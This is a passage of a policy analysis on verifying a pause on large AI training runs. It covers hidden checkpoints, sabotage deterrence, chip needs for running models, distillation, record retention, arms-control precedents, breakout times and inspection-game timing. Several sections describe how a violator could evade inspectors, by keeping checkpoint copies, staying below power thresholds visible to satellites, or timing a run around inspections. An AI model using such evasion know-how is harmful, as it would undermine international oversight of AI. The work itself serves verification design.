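The rules on force have the same gap. A party that has taken military or other forcible action must stop once the coalition certifies that "the relevant activities have ceased". A violator that switched off its cluster and kept a checkpoint in a safe could argue that it had met this condition.

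An added clause could forbid anyone to keep, run, share or further train a model from a halted training run, or any model derived from it. Finding a hidden copy years later, or finding someone using one, would then prove a new violation, though the clause wouldn't make hidden copies easier to find.

### Whether sabotage could stop a run

If a government refuses to halt its own run, others may consider stopping it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that they would. In the standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states keep each other from building a dominant AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. A state that tries "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). The attacks would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks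 and then to physical strikes.

MIRI replies that such attacks would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference long before the end and could go back to the last checkpoint from before the damage. Attacks on equipment might also damage only part of it. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines within its reach. If an attack disabled 11% of the reference cluster on day 72, the remaining chips would finish the run about nine days late.

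A threat only to delay an AI project may not deter a state that expects to gain world dominance from it. The state making the threat would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on unrelated targets, which would raise the risk of war. MIRI adds that sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them in the tabletop exercises its author had seen, which it calls a limited sample.

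Wildeford and Delaney make similar objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The target state can rebuild a data centre or move the training to another one, and it may threaten to retaliate. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that fears such a response may decide not to attack.

Other critics doubt that states would know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to a rival's progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A state might also attack by mistake after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. If the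 rival's progress is very fast, the state may notice nothing until it is too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states threaten sabotage. They expect the decisive phase, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to last months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. Today's large data centres are hard to hide underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take money and time that its owner would rather spend on research. They think the threat of sabotage is useful even if a determined state carries on, because it slows the project and reveals that state's intentions.

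Their reply doesn't address checkpoints directly, and the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of damage. If an attack spoils the model's training and the violator notices after ten days, the violator returns to a checkpoint from before the attack and loses 7% of the reference run. If an attack destroys the chips, the checkpoint is intact but the violator has to find somewhere to continue training. With only 2,000 chips left, the second half of the reference run would take about two years. Both outcomes count as "delay", and which is closer to the truth depends on how much spare capacity the violator has.

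In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the possible attacker. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack in ways that set American AI back by at least six months. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

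His second step already includes the six-month delay, so his numbers imply a 42% chance of the delay itself. The lower figure is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. These are one analyst's judgements, as he acknowledges, but a six-month delay would be longer than the whole reference run.

He also partly answers the point about checkpoints by suggesting that an attacker might tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for anything important. Unlike damage to a building, that suspicion would extend to every copy made after the supposed tampering. An owner that had kept older checkpoints could go back to one it still trusted, if it knew when the tampering began.

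Most of this debate assumes an open race with no agreed limits. An agreement like the one in the reference case would remove some of the difficulties, because a compute threshold is a clearer line than "dangerous progress" and inspections provide better evidence than espionage alone. MIRI concludes that deterrence would work better with earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits cyber operations, seizure and military strikes as a last resort. It allows a party with credible evidence to act on its own, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. This avoids the problem of the veto but lets one government judge when the evidence is good enough.

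### A violation that could wait

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows when a slow response can be good enough. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, but this one stood almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. An American satellite discovered it in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol*, after several years of construction. Analysts expected it to start operating in 1987.

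The United States immediately called the radar a violation but took years to decide how to respond. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that officials were still studying "appropriate and proportionate responses". The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It offered to dismantle the station if the Americans would keep to the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported.

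The Soviet negotiator said at the time that construction had stopped in October 1987, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* later gave the date as October 1988. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*). The first signs of dismantling appeared in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*), almost seven years after the discovery.

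The delay did the United States little harm. An unfinished radar can't direct missiles, and satellites could show whether the work continued. The Soviet Union couldn't copy the half-built station overnight and complete it somewhere else. It also wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, which the United States refused to conclude until the radar came down, so the Americans could wait. But a violator that expects a decisive advantage from its model may want to finish the run more than it wants anything from the other parties.

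An undeclared data centre that inspectors find before its chips arrive is in much the same position as the radar. Governments can argue about it for months, and the violator gains nothing as long as they keep watching the building. Once the chips are inside, the violator can move them to another site. Once training has begun, it can also save checkpoints, and the newest one becomes more capable each week that governments argue.

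## What detection after completion still achieves

If the verifier discovers the reference run on day 175, a month after its planned end, the violator already has a model with ten times the permitted training, and the verifier can't change that. Shavit notes that people can copy finished weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics chips. He treats the spread of such models as a separate problem that his monitoring system doesn't solve.

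The verifier can still influence how widely the violator uses the model, how well others defend themselves against it, and whether a more capable model follows.

### The time before large-scale use

Before the model can be widely used, the violator has to finish post-training and connect the model to the software and organisations that will use it. In the reference case, post-training would end around day 160 if it used 10% of the pretraining compute, and around day 290 if it used as much compute as pretraining. If the verifier discovers the run on day 145 and needs 60 days to close the cluster, the cluster closes on day 205, which is too late to stop the shorter post-training but prevents more than half of the longer one.

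Closing the cluster after training has finished makes it harder for the violator both to improve the model and to use it, because it probably needs the same chips to run the model. If it has only 2,000 chips elsewhere, it has to divide them between the two.

Large-scale use also takes organisation. A company that wants to sell access needs customers, and the customers' governments can forbid them from buying it. An army has to adapt its systems and train its staff. These delays give other governments some time, but they don't stop a few engineers from using the model privately.

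### How many chips a finished model needs

A "copy" of a model can mean a set of weights loaded onto chips, or one of the tasks the model is working on. A single loaded set can work on many tasks at once. The chips have to read the weights from memory each time they produce a token, and they can use the same reading to produce a token for every task in a batch.

One copy of a model with about a trillion weights fits on a single server. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gives instructions for running Kimi K2.6, which is about that size, on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Its newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The chip designer NVIDIA publishes recipes for running K3 on 32 H200s or on 16 of its newer GB200 or GB300 chips, and a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 H200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's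 *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

Operators often use more chips than the minimum because larger groups serve more tasks per chip. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network is split into separate parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so it uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), DeepSeek spreads these experts over 320 chips when the model is producing text, with extra copies of the most heavily used experts.

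Running 100,000 tasks at once takes far more hardware than running a few. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, replays recorded programming work by AI agents and counts how many agents a system can serve before they become too slow. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 served 57.5 agents and one H200 served 1.4, at 30 tokens per second for each agent.

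| Chip and model | Tasks at once per chip | Chips for 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026 test) | 57.5 | about 1,740 |
| H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026 test) | 1.4 | about 71,400 |
| H800, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (DeepSeek's own service, 2025) | about 50 | about 2,000 |
| H100, the reference model (calculated) | about 7 | about 13,700 |

The H800 row uses figures that DeepSeek published for one day of its service in February 2025, as reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. An average of about 1,800 chips produced 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, which implies roughly 90,000 streams of text at any moment.

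The H800 belongs to the same generation as the H200, yet it handled about 35 times as many tasks. Its tasks were easier because the model was less than half the size and had to take into account about 5,000 tokens of earlier text, compared with an average of 27,000 for the programming agents. Engineering probably explains part of the difference too. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) says that NVIDIA tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis' own staff set up the H200 and may have left more room for improvement. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* similarly attributes the H200 generation's trouble with Kimi K3 largely to a lack of tuned software. A violator with good engineers might therefore need far fewer than 71,400 older chips.

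The last row is an estimate for the model in the reference case, which uses all its 9.1 × 10¹¹ weights for every token because it isn't a mixture of experts. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.82 × 10¹² FLOP. At 30 tokens per second each, 100,000 tasks need 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 13,700 H100s running at 40% of their peak. The true number of chips is probably higher, because chips often run less efficiently when producing text and the model also has to read its input. On the same assumptions, the violator's original cluster could comfortably run 100,000 tasks, 2,000 remaining chips could run about 15,000, and the 16 chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored could run about a hundred at most.

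Taking away chips works against harms that depend on a large volume of output. A government would need thousands of chips to read a whole population's messages, as would a developer to replace tens of thousands of research staff. Restricting chips does almost nothing about harms that need only one good answer, such as a weapon design or an unknown flaw in widely used software. Even a single task running at 30 tokens per second produces 2.6 million tokens a day, enough for about twenty long novels.

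Newer chips also make large-scale use easier to hide. By NVIDIA's figures, the chips needed to run 100,000 agents draw about 38 megawatts if they are H200s, but only 1.6 megawatts if they are GB300s. Even with cooling and other equipment, the GB300 site would be well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites become useful.

A register might miss some chips that could run the model. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's verification paper points to a growing market for chips designed only to run models, which would probably be inefficient at pretraining. If an agreement counted only good training chips, a violator might be able to buy these chips freely. The paper itself suggests monitoring a model's use by keeping its weights inside one closely watched data centre. After a covert run, that helps only if no copy of the weights has left the data centre.

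### Running the largest models on a laptop

Shavit's 2023 remark about consumer hardware is still literally true in 2026, even though models are now larger. On Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3, the developers of WASTE report running the full model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. They compressed the weights to about 1.05 terabytes and kept most of them on the laptop's internal drive. For each token, the program reads only the experts it needs, which is still about 17 gigabytes.

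The laptop produces about one token every three seconds. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 minutes, and an agent that has to read long files and try several approaches could take weeks on a job that a server finishes in hours. The compression also changes the experts' weights by about 19% on average. The developers checked the program's calculations closely, but this doesn't show that the compressed model is as good at difficult tasks as the original.

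The method depends on the mixture-of-experts design. To run the reference model, the same laptop would have to read every weight for every token, which would take more than 20 seconds per token after similar compression. A 1,000-token answer would take over six hours. A verifier can expect ordinary computers to limit how fast people can use a very large model, but not to stop someone who wants a few answers and is prepared to wait.

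### Defences against a known model

If inspectors obtain the finished weights, they can test what the model does instead of guessing what a half-trained one might have become. If the model can find security flaws, governments could run it on their own software in an isolated building and repair the flaws it finds before the violator exploits them.

Preparing defences after a run is detected works best when flaws can be repaired quickly. A software company can write a correction in days, but the owners of hospital computers or factory equipment may take months to install it, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Defences against biological weapons take longer still, since a country may need new vaccines or closer checks on laboratories that sell DNA. If the verifier knows only that a large run took place and has no access to the model, it will struggle to decide which of these defences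 to prepare.

### Keeping the model out of its successor

A violator can train a new model starting from a finished one. Shavit's rule that every run must begin from reproducible random weights would expose this on monitored chips.

The violator could instead train a new network from random weights on text that the forbidden model had written, in a run that stayed below the limit. Having the reference model write a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 days on 2,000 H100s. The new network would probably be weaker than the forbidden model, but better than the permitted compute would normally allow. Inspectors would have to examine where the training data came from, since the run's compute would look legal.

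Text generated by a forbidden model often resembles ordinary writing, and a violator could mix it with text from other sources. Inspectors would have a better chance of identifying it if they had the model and could measure how closely its predictions matched the suspicious text. Even then, a match might only show that the model and the text's source had learned from similar material.

### Punishment and the monitoring gap

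Punishment can remove some of what the violator gained. Other governments can ban products built with the model, prosecute those responsible, or cut off the supply of new chips for years. These measures hurt a company that depends on foreign customers more than they hurt a government that wanted the model for its own army, especially if that government values the model more than the trade it loses.

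The discovery can also help inspectors find other violations. If 20,000 chips reached the secret cluster through a false buyer, inspectors can trace what else that buyer bought. If the violator falsified training records, inspectors can recheck old records for the same trick. Late detection is useful even if the violator keeps its model, because the same method might have hidden several runs.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar experience in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at sites they had been visiting for years. They had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997, the IAEA approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, but it applies only in countries that accept it. In the six years before that, another country could have hidden a programme the same way.

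### Why proof is often stronger after the end

A violator caught on day 20 of the reference run can dispute the measurement, because the run has only just passed the limit. By day 145 the total is ten times the limit, and no reasonable error in estimating the chips' efficiency could mean the run was actually under it.

A finished run also leaves far more evidence. If each of the 20,000 chips takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the cluster will have taken about 10,000 snapshots after the run passed the limit by day 20, and about 260,000 by the end. By then, almost every chip holds evidence of clearly forbidden training.

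Inspectors can compare the snapshots of weights that chips take during training with the finished model and its checkpoints. Shavit points out that chips could also take snapshots while running a model. If one of these matched the forbidden weights, it would show that the owner had used them on that chip, which would help inspectors prove continued use after an order to stop.

Once the run has finished, electricity records cover all of it. At 20 megawatts, the reference cluster uses about 70 gigawatt-hours in 145 days, which the owner has to explain. A longer record averages out random meter errors, but it doesn't correct a constant error, such as inspectors always overestimating how much power the declared work needs.

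Inspectors can use the model's number of weights and its loss to estimate roughly how much text it was trained on, and therefore how much compute its owner used. Better data or a better design could produce the same loss with less compute, so this estimate supports the other evidence but can't replace it.

Time also helps the violator, because staff can leave the country, electricity companies delete old bills, and the violator can destroy records it was supposed to keep. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. That works for a registered cluster with a duty to keep records, but the owner of an innocent factory may also have no bills from five years ago.

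Shavit's design requires training records to be kept only until inspectors have examined them. That period is too short for late discovery, because an informant may reveal years later that the records were false. By comparison, the EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer's European representative to keep a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Keeping the evidence longer needn't cost much. The hashes of all 290,000 snapshots in the reference run take up about 9 megabytes, so the verifier could keep them permanently. One full checkpoint for every ten days of training, plus the training text, would fit on about fourteen 20-terabyte drives. A reasonable rule would require keeping the checkpoints and text for at least ten years, and longer if an investigation is open. The rule should also cover electricity companies and chip sellers, because the operators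 of a secret cluster won't keep honest records for inspectors.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Even ten years would have been too short for one of the largest known violations of an arms control treaty, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The convention bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons but has no inspection system. In the same years, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug producer.

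In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a biological weapons accident. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders couldn't establish the cause for more than a decade.

Much of what Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. They could describe which institutes did the work and what each one made, details that satellite images could not show.

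The United States and Britain confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their experts visited four sites the following January. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. The United States later helped Kazakhstan dismantle a huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, and Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

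But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the visits to other sites ended in the mid-1990s. The American government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme. Nobody could remove what the scientists had learned, and a small tube can hold enough dried bacteria for a laboratory to grow more.

The discovery only partly explains what did change. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the new Russian government wanted Western money and goodwill. By then Stepnogorsk was in independent Kazakhstan, whose government wanted the plant gone.

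Inspectors can find, watch and dismantle a training cluster, as they could the Soviet bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk. A checkpoint is harder to find and control, like a tube of bacteria. Dismantling the Soviet plants years later still reduced the danger because the Soviet Union had never used its stockpile in a major war. But a violator with a finished AI model could have been using it every day since the run ended.

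### Three kinds of violation

How much harm a late discovery can prevent depends largely on how the model causes it. At one extreme, the harm builds up through use over years, as when a government gradually automates the surveillance of its citizens. If the harm is the same each year for five years, a verifier that discovers the model and removes the chips after one year prevents 80% of it. If the harm doubles each year as the system expands, the same response prevents about 97%. In such cases, discovering the run on day 175 instead of day 72 may make little difference, provided the verifier can actually remove the chips.

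Removing chips hardly helps when the harm comes from a single leaked copy. The violator or a thief might publish the weights, or a small group might need just one dangerous answer. Until the model leaks, a late discovery can still give inspectors a chance to find the files. If the chance of a leak is 3% a month, there is a 69% chance that the model hasn't leaked after a year. Once it has leaked, the remaining options are mostly defensive, and it matters little whether the verifier learns of the run a day or a year later.

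A late discovery is also worth little if the model speeds up the development of its own successors. Suppose the violator needs 12 months to develop the first successor, but each new model halves the time needed for the next. It has one successor after 12 months, two after 18 and three after 21. A verifier that discovers the project at month 21 instead of month 12 then faces a model two generations further on. If each successor instead takes 12 months, a nine-month delay may add no successors.

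In 2026, AI systems write much of the code at leading developers and carry out some research tasks under human direction. That is a large change in how people work, but it doesn't amount to a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research as a whole, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and work out which results to trust. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI can speed up and half to waiting for chips. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55% of the original time, which is about 1.8 times the original pace. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would only double.

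The amount of AI-written code or a faster time on one task can't establish that successor models are arriving faster. Better evidence would be developers making comparable improvements in half the usual time, several times in a row, without a matching increase in chips. The number of chips matters because a larger cluster could produce the same speed-up without any help from AI.

A late response can also slow a violator whose model does research, because the violator still needs chips. At the original efficiency, a violator left with 2,000 H100s would need about 1,450 days for another 10²⁶ FLOP run. To match that run within a year, it would first have to find improvements that cut the compute needed to a quarter, and the AI researchers looking for them would use some of the same chips.

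## Weighing early against late detection

Nuclear inspectors can't watch every store of uranium every day, so they had to decide how late a discovery can come and still be useful. They start from the time a violator would need to turn stolen material into a weapon.

### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

The IAEA calls this the conversion time. It covers turning nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, but not transport or final assembly. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA assumes that the violator already has the plants it needs, has tested the process, and has built the rest of the bomb. The agency then sets a goal for how soon its inspectors should discover that material is missing.

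| Material | Conversion time | Goal for discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals mostly follow the conversion times, but the goal for metal is at least three times as long as its conversion time, so a state could have finished weapon parts ready before the inspectors' next visit. The IAEA also accepts longer delays in countries where it has concluded that nothing is hidden. By the 2022 edition of the glossary, the IAEA was tailoring its inspections to each country and using detection time more loosely, as an estimate of how long it has to notice a step towards a weapon.

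A checkpoint also has something like a conversion time. The violator's day-72 checkpoint needs about eight days of cool-down on the original cluster and a few hours of fine-tuning, so its conversion time is similar to that of plutonium metal. On 2,000 chips the cool-down takes 80 days, which is closer to the conversion time of used fuel. A verifier as cautious as the IAEA would assume that the violator has plenty of chips and would try to discover an active run within a week or two. It could allow a few months to discover a hidden cluster that hasn't started training.

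### Nitze's test

American officials judged arms control treaties by a looser standard. The negotiator Paul Nitze described it to senators considering the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. He said that if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

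His test doesn't set a fixed number of days. The deadline depends on how soon the violator benefits and how long the response takes, and a small violation may have no deadline. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate, lists several Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that had no military importance, such as parking missiles briefly outside the boundaries of two destruction sites. In a more serious case, the United States learned in early 1990 that three Eastern European countries had 72 Soviet-made missiles of a banned type. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, so these 72 hardly changed the military balance, even though they were discovered late.

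Secretary of State James Baker repeated the test in 1992 and added that inspectors should notice patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger. An AI agreement would need the same addition, because a developer might use dozens of undeclared runs of 10²³ FLOP, each too small to matter by itself, to work out the methods for one large run.

The reference run is clearly large enough to count as significant, but halting it on day 72 meets only part of Nitze's test. The verifier has responded before the run finished, but it hasn't denied the violator the benefit of the first 72 days if a copy of the checkpoint survives.

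### Breakout time and the Iran deal

As well as improving inspections, the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the country's breakout time. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* defines this as the time Iran would take to gather enough fissile material for one weapon, which doesn't include the time to build it.

In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry put Iran's breakout time at about two months and called six to 12 months "significantly more", according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry: Talks Aim to Extend Breakout Window*. Under the final deal, Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The White House said this would extend the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade.

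The value of a year's warning depends on what governments can do with it. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in December 2014, one speaker accepted that a year would give time to respond, but thought military action would probably be the only option left by then. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz was more confident and promised "ample time to respond" in his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015).

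The extra time also lasts only as long as the limits do. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. The Arms Control Association (2021) put Iran's breakout time in December 2020 at three to four months.

### A breakout time for an AI pause

A proposal from September 2026 applies this method to AI. It would cap the capability of permitted models at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous one, meaning AI that improves itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. The margin is this long because governments need at least one year to react and any estimate could be badly wrong. An agreement that aims for three years and gets one is still workable, but one that aims for a year and gets four months may not be.

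The argument for setting the limit well below the danger level is that AI progress speeds up as each model helps researchers build the next. Suppose going from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous model takes 12 months, and going from 80% to 100% takes six. A pause at 60% leaves 18 months to catch and stop a violator, while a pause at 80% leaves six. If governments need 60 days to respond, inspectors have about 16 months to detect the violation in the first case and four in the second.

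How much AI speeds up its own development is uncertain, since researchers also need chips and time for experiments. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on self-improvement. Uranium enrichment is similar in that most of the work comes at the low end. A state that has enriched uranium to 60% has done nearly all the work of reaching the 90% usually used in weapons, so the Iran deal set its limit at 3.67%.

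Two to three years would be hard to achieve. The proposal's author believes that self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, and would delete some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. But the best models with published weights are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. Deleting the leading models would therefore add roughly six to eight months, and limits on chips would have to provide the rest.

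The reference case shows how strict those limits would have to be. Suppose a 10²⁶ FLOP model is dangerous and everyone may legally have a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. A violator that continues training the permitted model needs another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Breakout time | Most H100s a violator may have | The same, if the compute needed halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 130 days | 20,000 | about 17,500 |
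| 2 years | about 3,600 | about 1,650 |
| 3 years | about 2,400 | about 700 |

The limit applies to all the chips that a violator could use before anyone stopped it, including declared ones. An agreement that kept violators within this limit could work even if detection were quite slow. If breakout took two years and the response took 60 days, inspectors could take 22 months to find the run and still prevent the dangerous model.

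### Seized uranium and seized checkpoints

The comparison with uranium fails once the verifier has seized something, because the violator may have kept a copy of the model. Iran needs centrifuges and months of work to replace uranium it has shipped abroad. Seizing four-fifths of a uranium stock leaves the violator with a fifth, but a violator who loses four of five copies of a checkpoint still has the whole model.

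But uranium can be hard to seize too. Iran stopped admitting inspectors to its nuclear sites after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. In November 2026, the IAEA still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that is enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure. The discovery goal for such material is one month, and inspectors had by then been without access for 17 months. The IAEA had already called verification "long overdue" in June, in a report described in the Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*.

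Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the strikes. A forceful response can therefore leave the verifier unable to detect the next violation. This would matter even more under an AI agreement, because without inspections the holder of a hidden checkpoint can copy it and continue to train it, whereas the amount of missing uranium doesn't grow.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied the timing of inspections since the Cold War. In an inspection game, an inspector can make only a few visits, the violator knows this, and each chooses when to act. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of game. In "playing for time" games, the violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. In "critical time" games, the inspector wins only if it discovers the violation within a fixed period, such as the IAEA's conversion time.

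Diamond solved a simple game of playing for time in 1982, and Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, restate the result and extend it. Suppose inspectors examine a site thoroughly at the end of every year and can make one extra inspection in between. The result depends on four assumptions:

- The violator will cheat at some point in the year and chooses only when to start.
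- It can't tell when the extra inspection takes place.
- An inspection always exposes a violation that has already started.
- The violator's gain is proportional to the time it goes undetected.

If the inspectors always came at midyear, the violator could start just after they left and go undetected for half a year. They do better by choosing the day at random, with a probability of −ln(1 − *s*) that they have come by the time a fraction *s* of the year has passed. This probability reaches 100% at about day 231. They never come later, because a violation that starts late in the year has little time to run. If the violator starts on any day up to day 231, it can expect to go undetected for 1/e of the year, or 134 days. No other schedule guarantees a lower figure.

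Rothenstein and Zamir allow for inspection errors. If the extra inspection misses a violation 10% of the time, the expected undetected time rises from 134 days to 148, and if it misses half of them, to 221. A 5% chance of a false alarm adds only about two days. But if the violator can see the inspectors arrive, random timing no longer helps, because the violator can wait until they have left. The shortest undetected time the inspectors can then guarantee is half a year.

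Diamond's schedule suits a factory that pollutes a river, where each extra day does about as much damage as the one before. It can fail badly against a training run. Suppose the violator in the reference case cares only about finishing its 145-day run before anyone finds it. If it starts on day 220, the run finishes just as the annual inspection is due, and there is a 92% chance that the extra inspection has already taken place. The violator therefore nearly always gets its model, even though the average undetected time is still the 134 days that the schedule guarantees.

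Inspectors who know that the run takes 145 days can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to visit on day 144 or day 221. Any run that could finish within the year is under way on at least one of those days, so they catch it at least half the time. By Diamond's measure this schedule is worse, because a violator that starts on day 0 goes undetected for about 182 days on average.

The value of a run to its owner rises unevenly during training. For the first 15 days, the violator gets nothing that it couldn't have had legally. The model's loss then falls more and more slowly, but a short period of training near the end can add a great deal of skill. Once training is over, the value depends on how the model is used. A payoff that grows with time fits a model that does harm gradually, as in mass surveillance. For a leaked model, assuming such a payoff overstates the value of finding it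 a week sooner. If the model speeds up the development of its successors, the same assumption understates what each extra week is worth to the violator.

Diamond's game also assumes that the violator will cheat. In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty find conditions under which the violator prefers to obey. As Avenhaus and Krieger point out, answering any question about deterrence requires estimates of what the violator gains from undetected cheating and what it loses if the inspector discovers the cheating.

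### Two regimes compared

Suppose a successful covert run is worth 100 units to the violator. Under Regime A, the verifier catches half of all covert runs midway, and a caught violator keeps a partial model worth 30. Under Regime B, the verifier catches 90% of runs, but only after completion, so a caught violator keeps the full model, worth 100. Under both regimes, a caught violator faces a penalty.

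A violator can then expect to gain

100 − *p* × (100 − *r* + *P*),

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *r* is the value it keeps if caught, and *P* is the penalty.

| | Regime A (early) | Regime B (late but surer) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain before penalties | 65 | 100 |
| Expected gain with a penalty of 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Expected gain with a penalty of 120 | 5 | −8 |
| Penalty needed to deter | above 130 | above 111 |

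With a penalty of 120, only the late regime deters cheating, because the violator is much more likely to be penalized under it. With a penalty of 50, cheating is worthwhile under both regimes, but the violator gains less under the early one. At a penalty of 87.5, the violator gains the same under both.

A penalty makes the violator worse off but doesn't take away the model, so other countries face a full model whenever someone cheats under Regime B. Those who cheat keep an average capability of 65 under Regime A and 100 under Regime B. If Regime A were certain not to deter cheating, Regime B would need more than a 35% chance of deterring it to leave would-be violators with less capability on average.

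Deterrence depends on the penalty the violator expects. If it sees only an even chance that other governments will carry out their threat, a penalty of 240 becomes an expected penalty of 120. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* records that officials who defended the INF Treaty argued that the ability to detect and answer violations would deter cheating. Critics replied in the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so the Soviet Union had kept its gains with little penalty. If the critics were right, surer detection alone would not have done much to deter violations.

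Some violators may be impossible to deter. If a government believes its survival depends on the model, success might be worth 1,000 to it, and the penalties needed rise to 1,300 and 1,111. Other governments may be unable or unwilling to impose penalties that large. If so, stopping the run early is the only part of either regime that still works.

### What copied checkpoints do to the early regime

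The 30 in Regime A is based on the assumption that a halt removes most of the value. A violator that has a copy of its checkpoint and enough spare chips keeps much more of that value.

| Value kept after a midway halt | Expected gain under A before penalties | Penalty needed under A | Does a penalty of 120 deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | above 100 | Yes |
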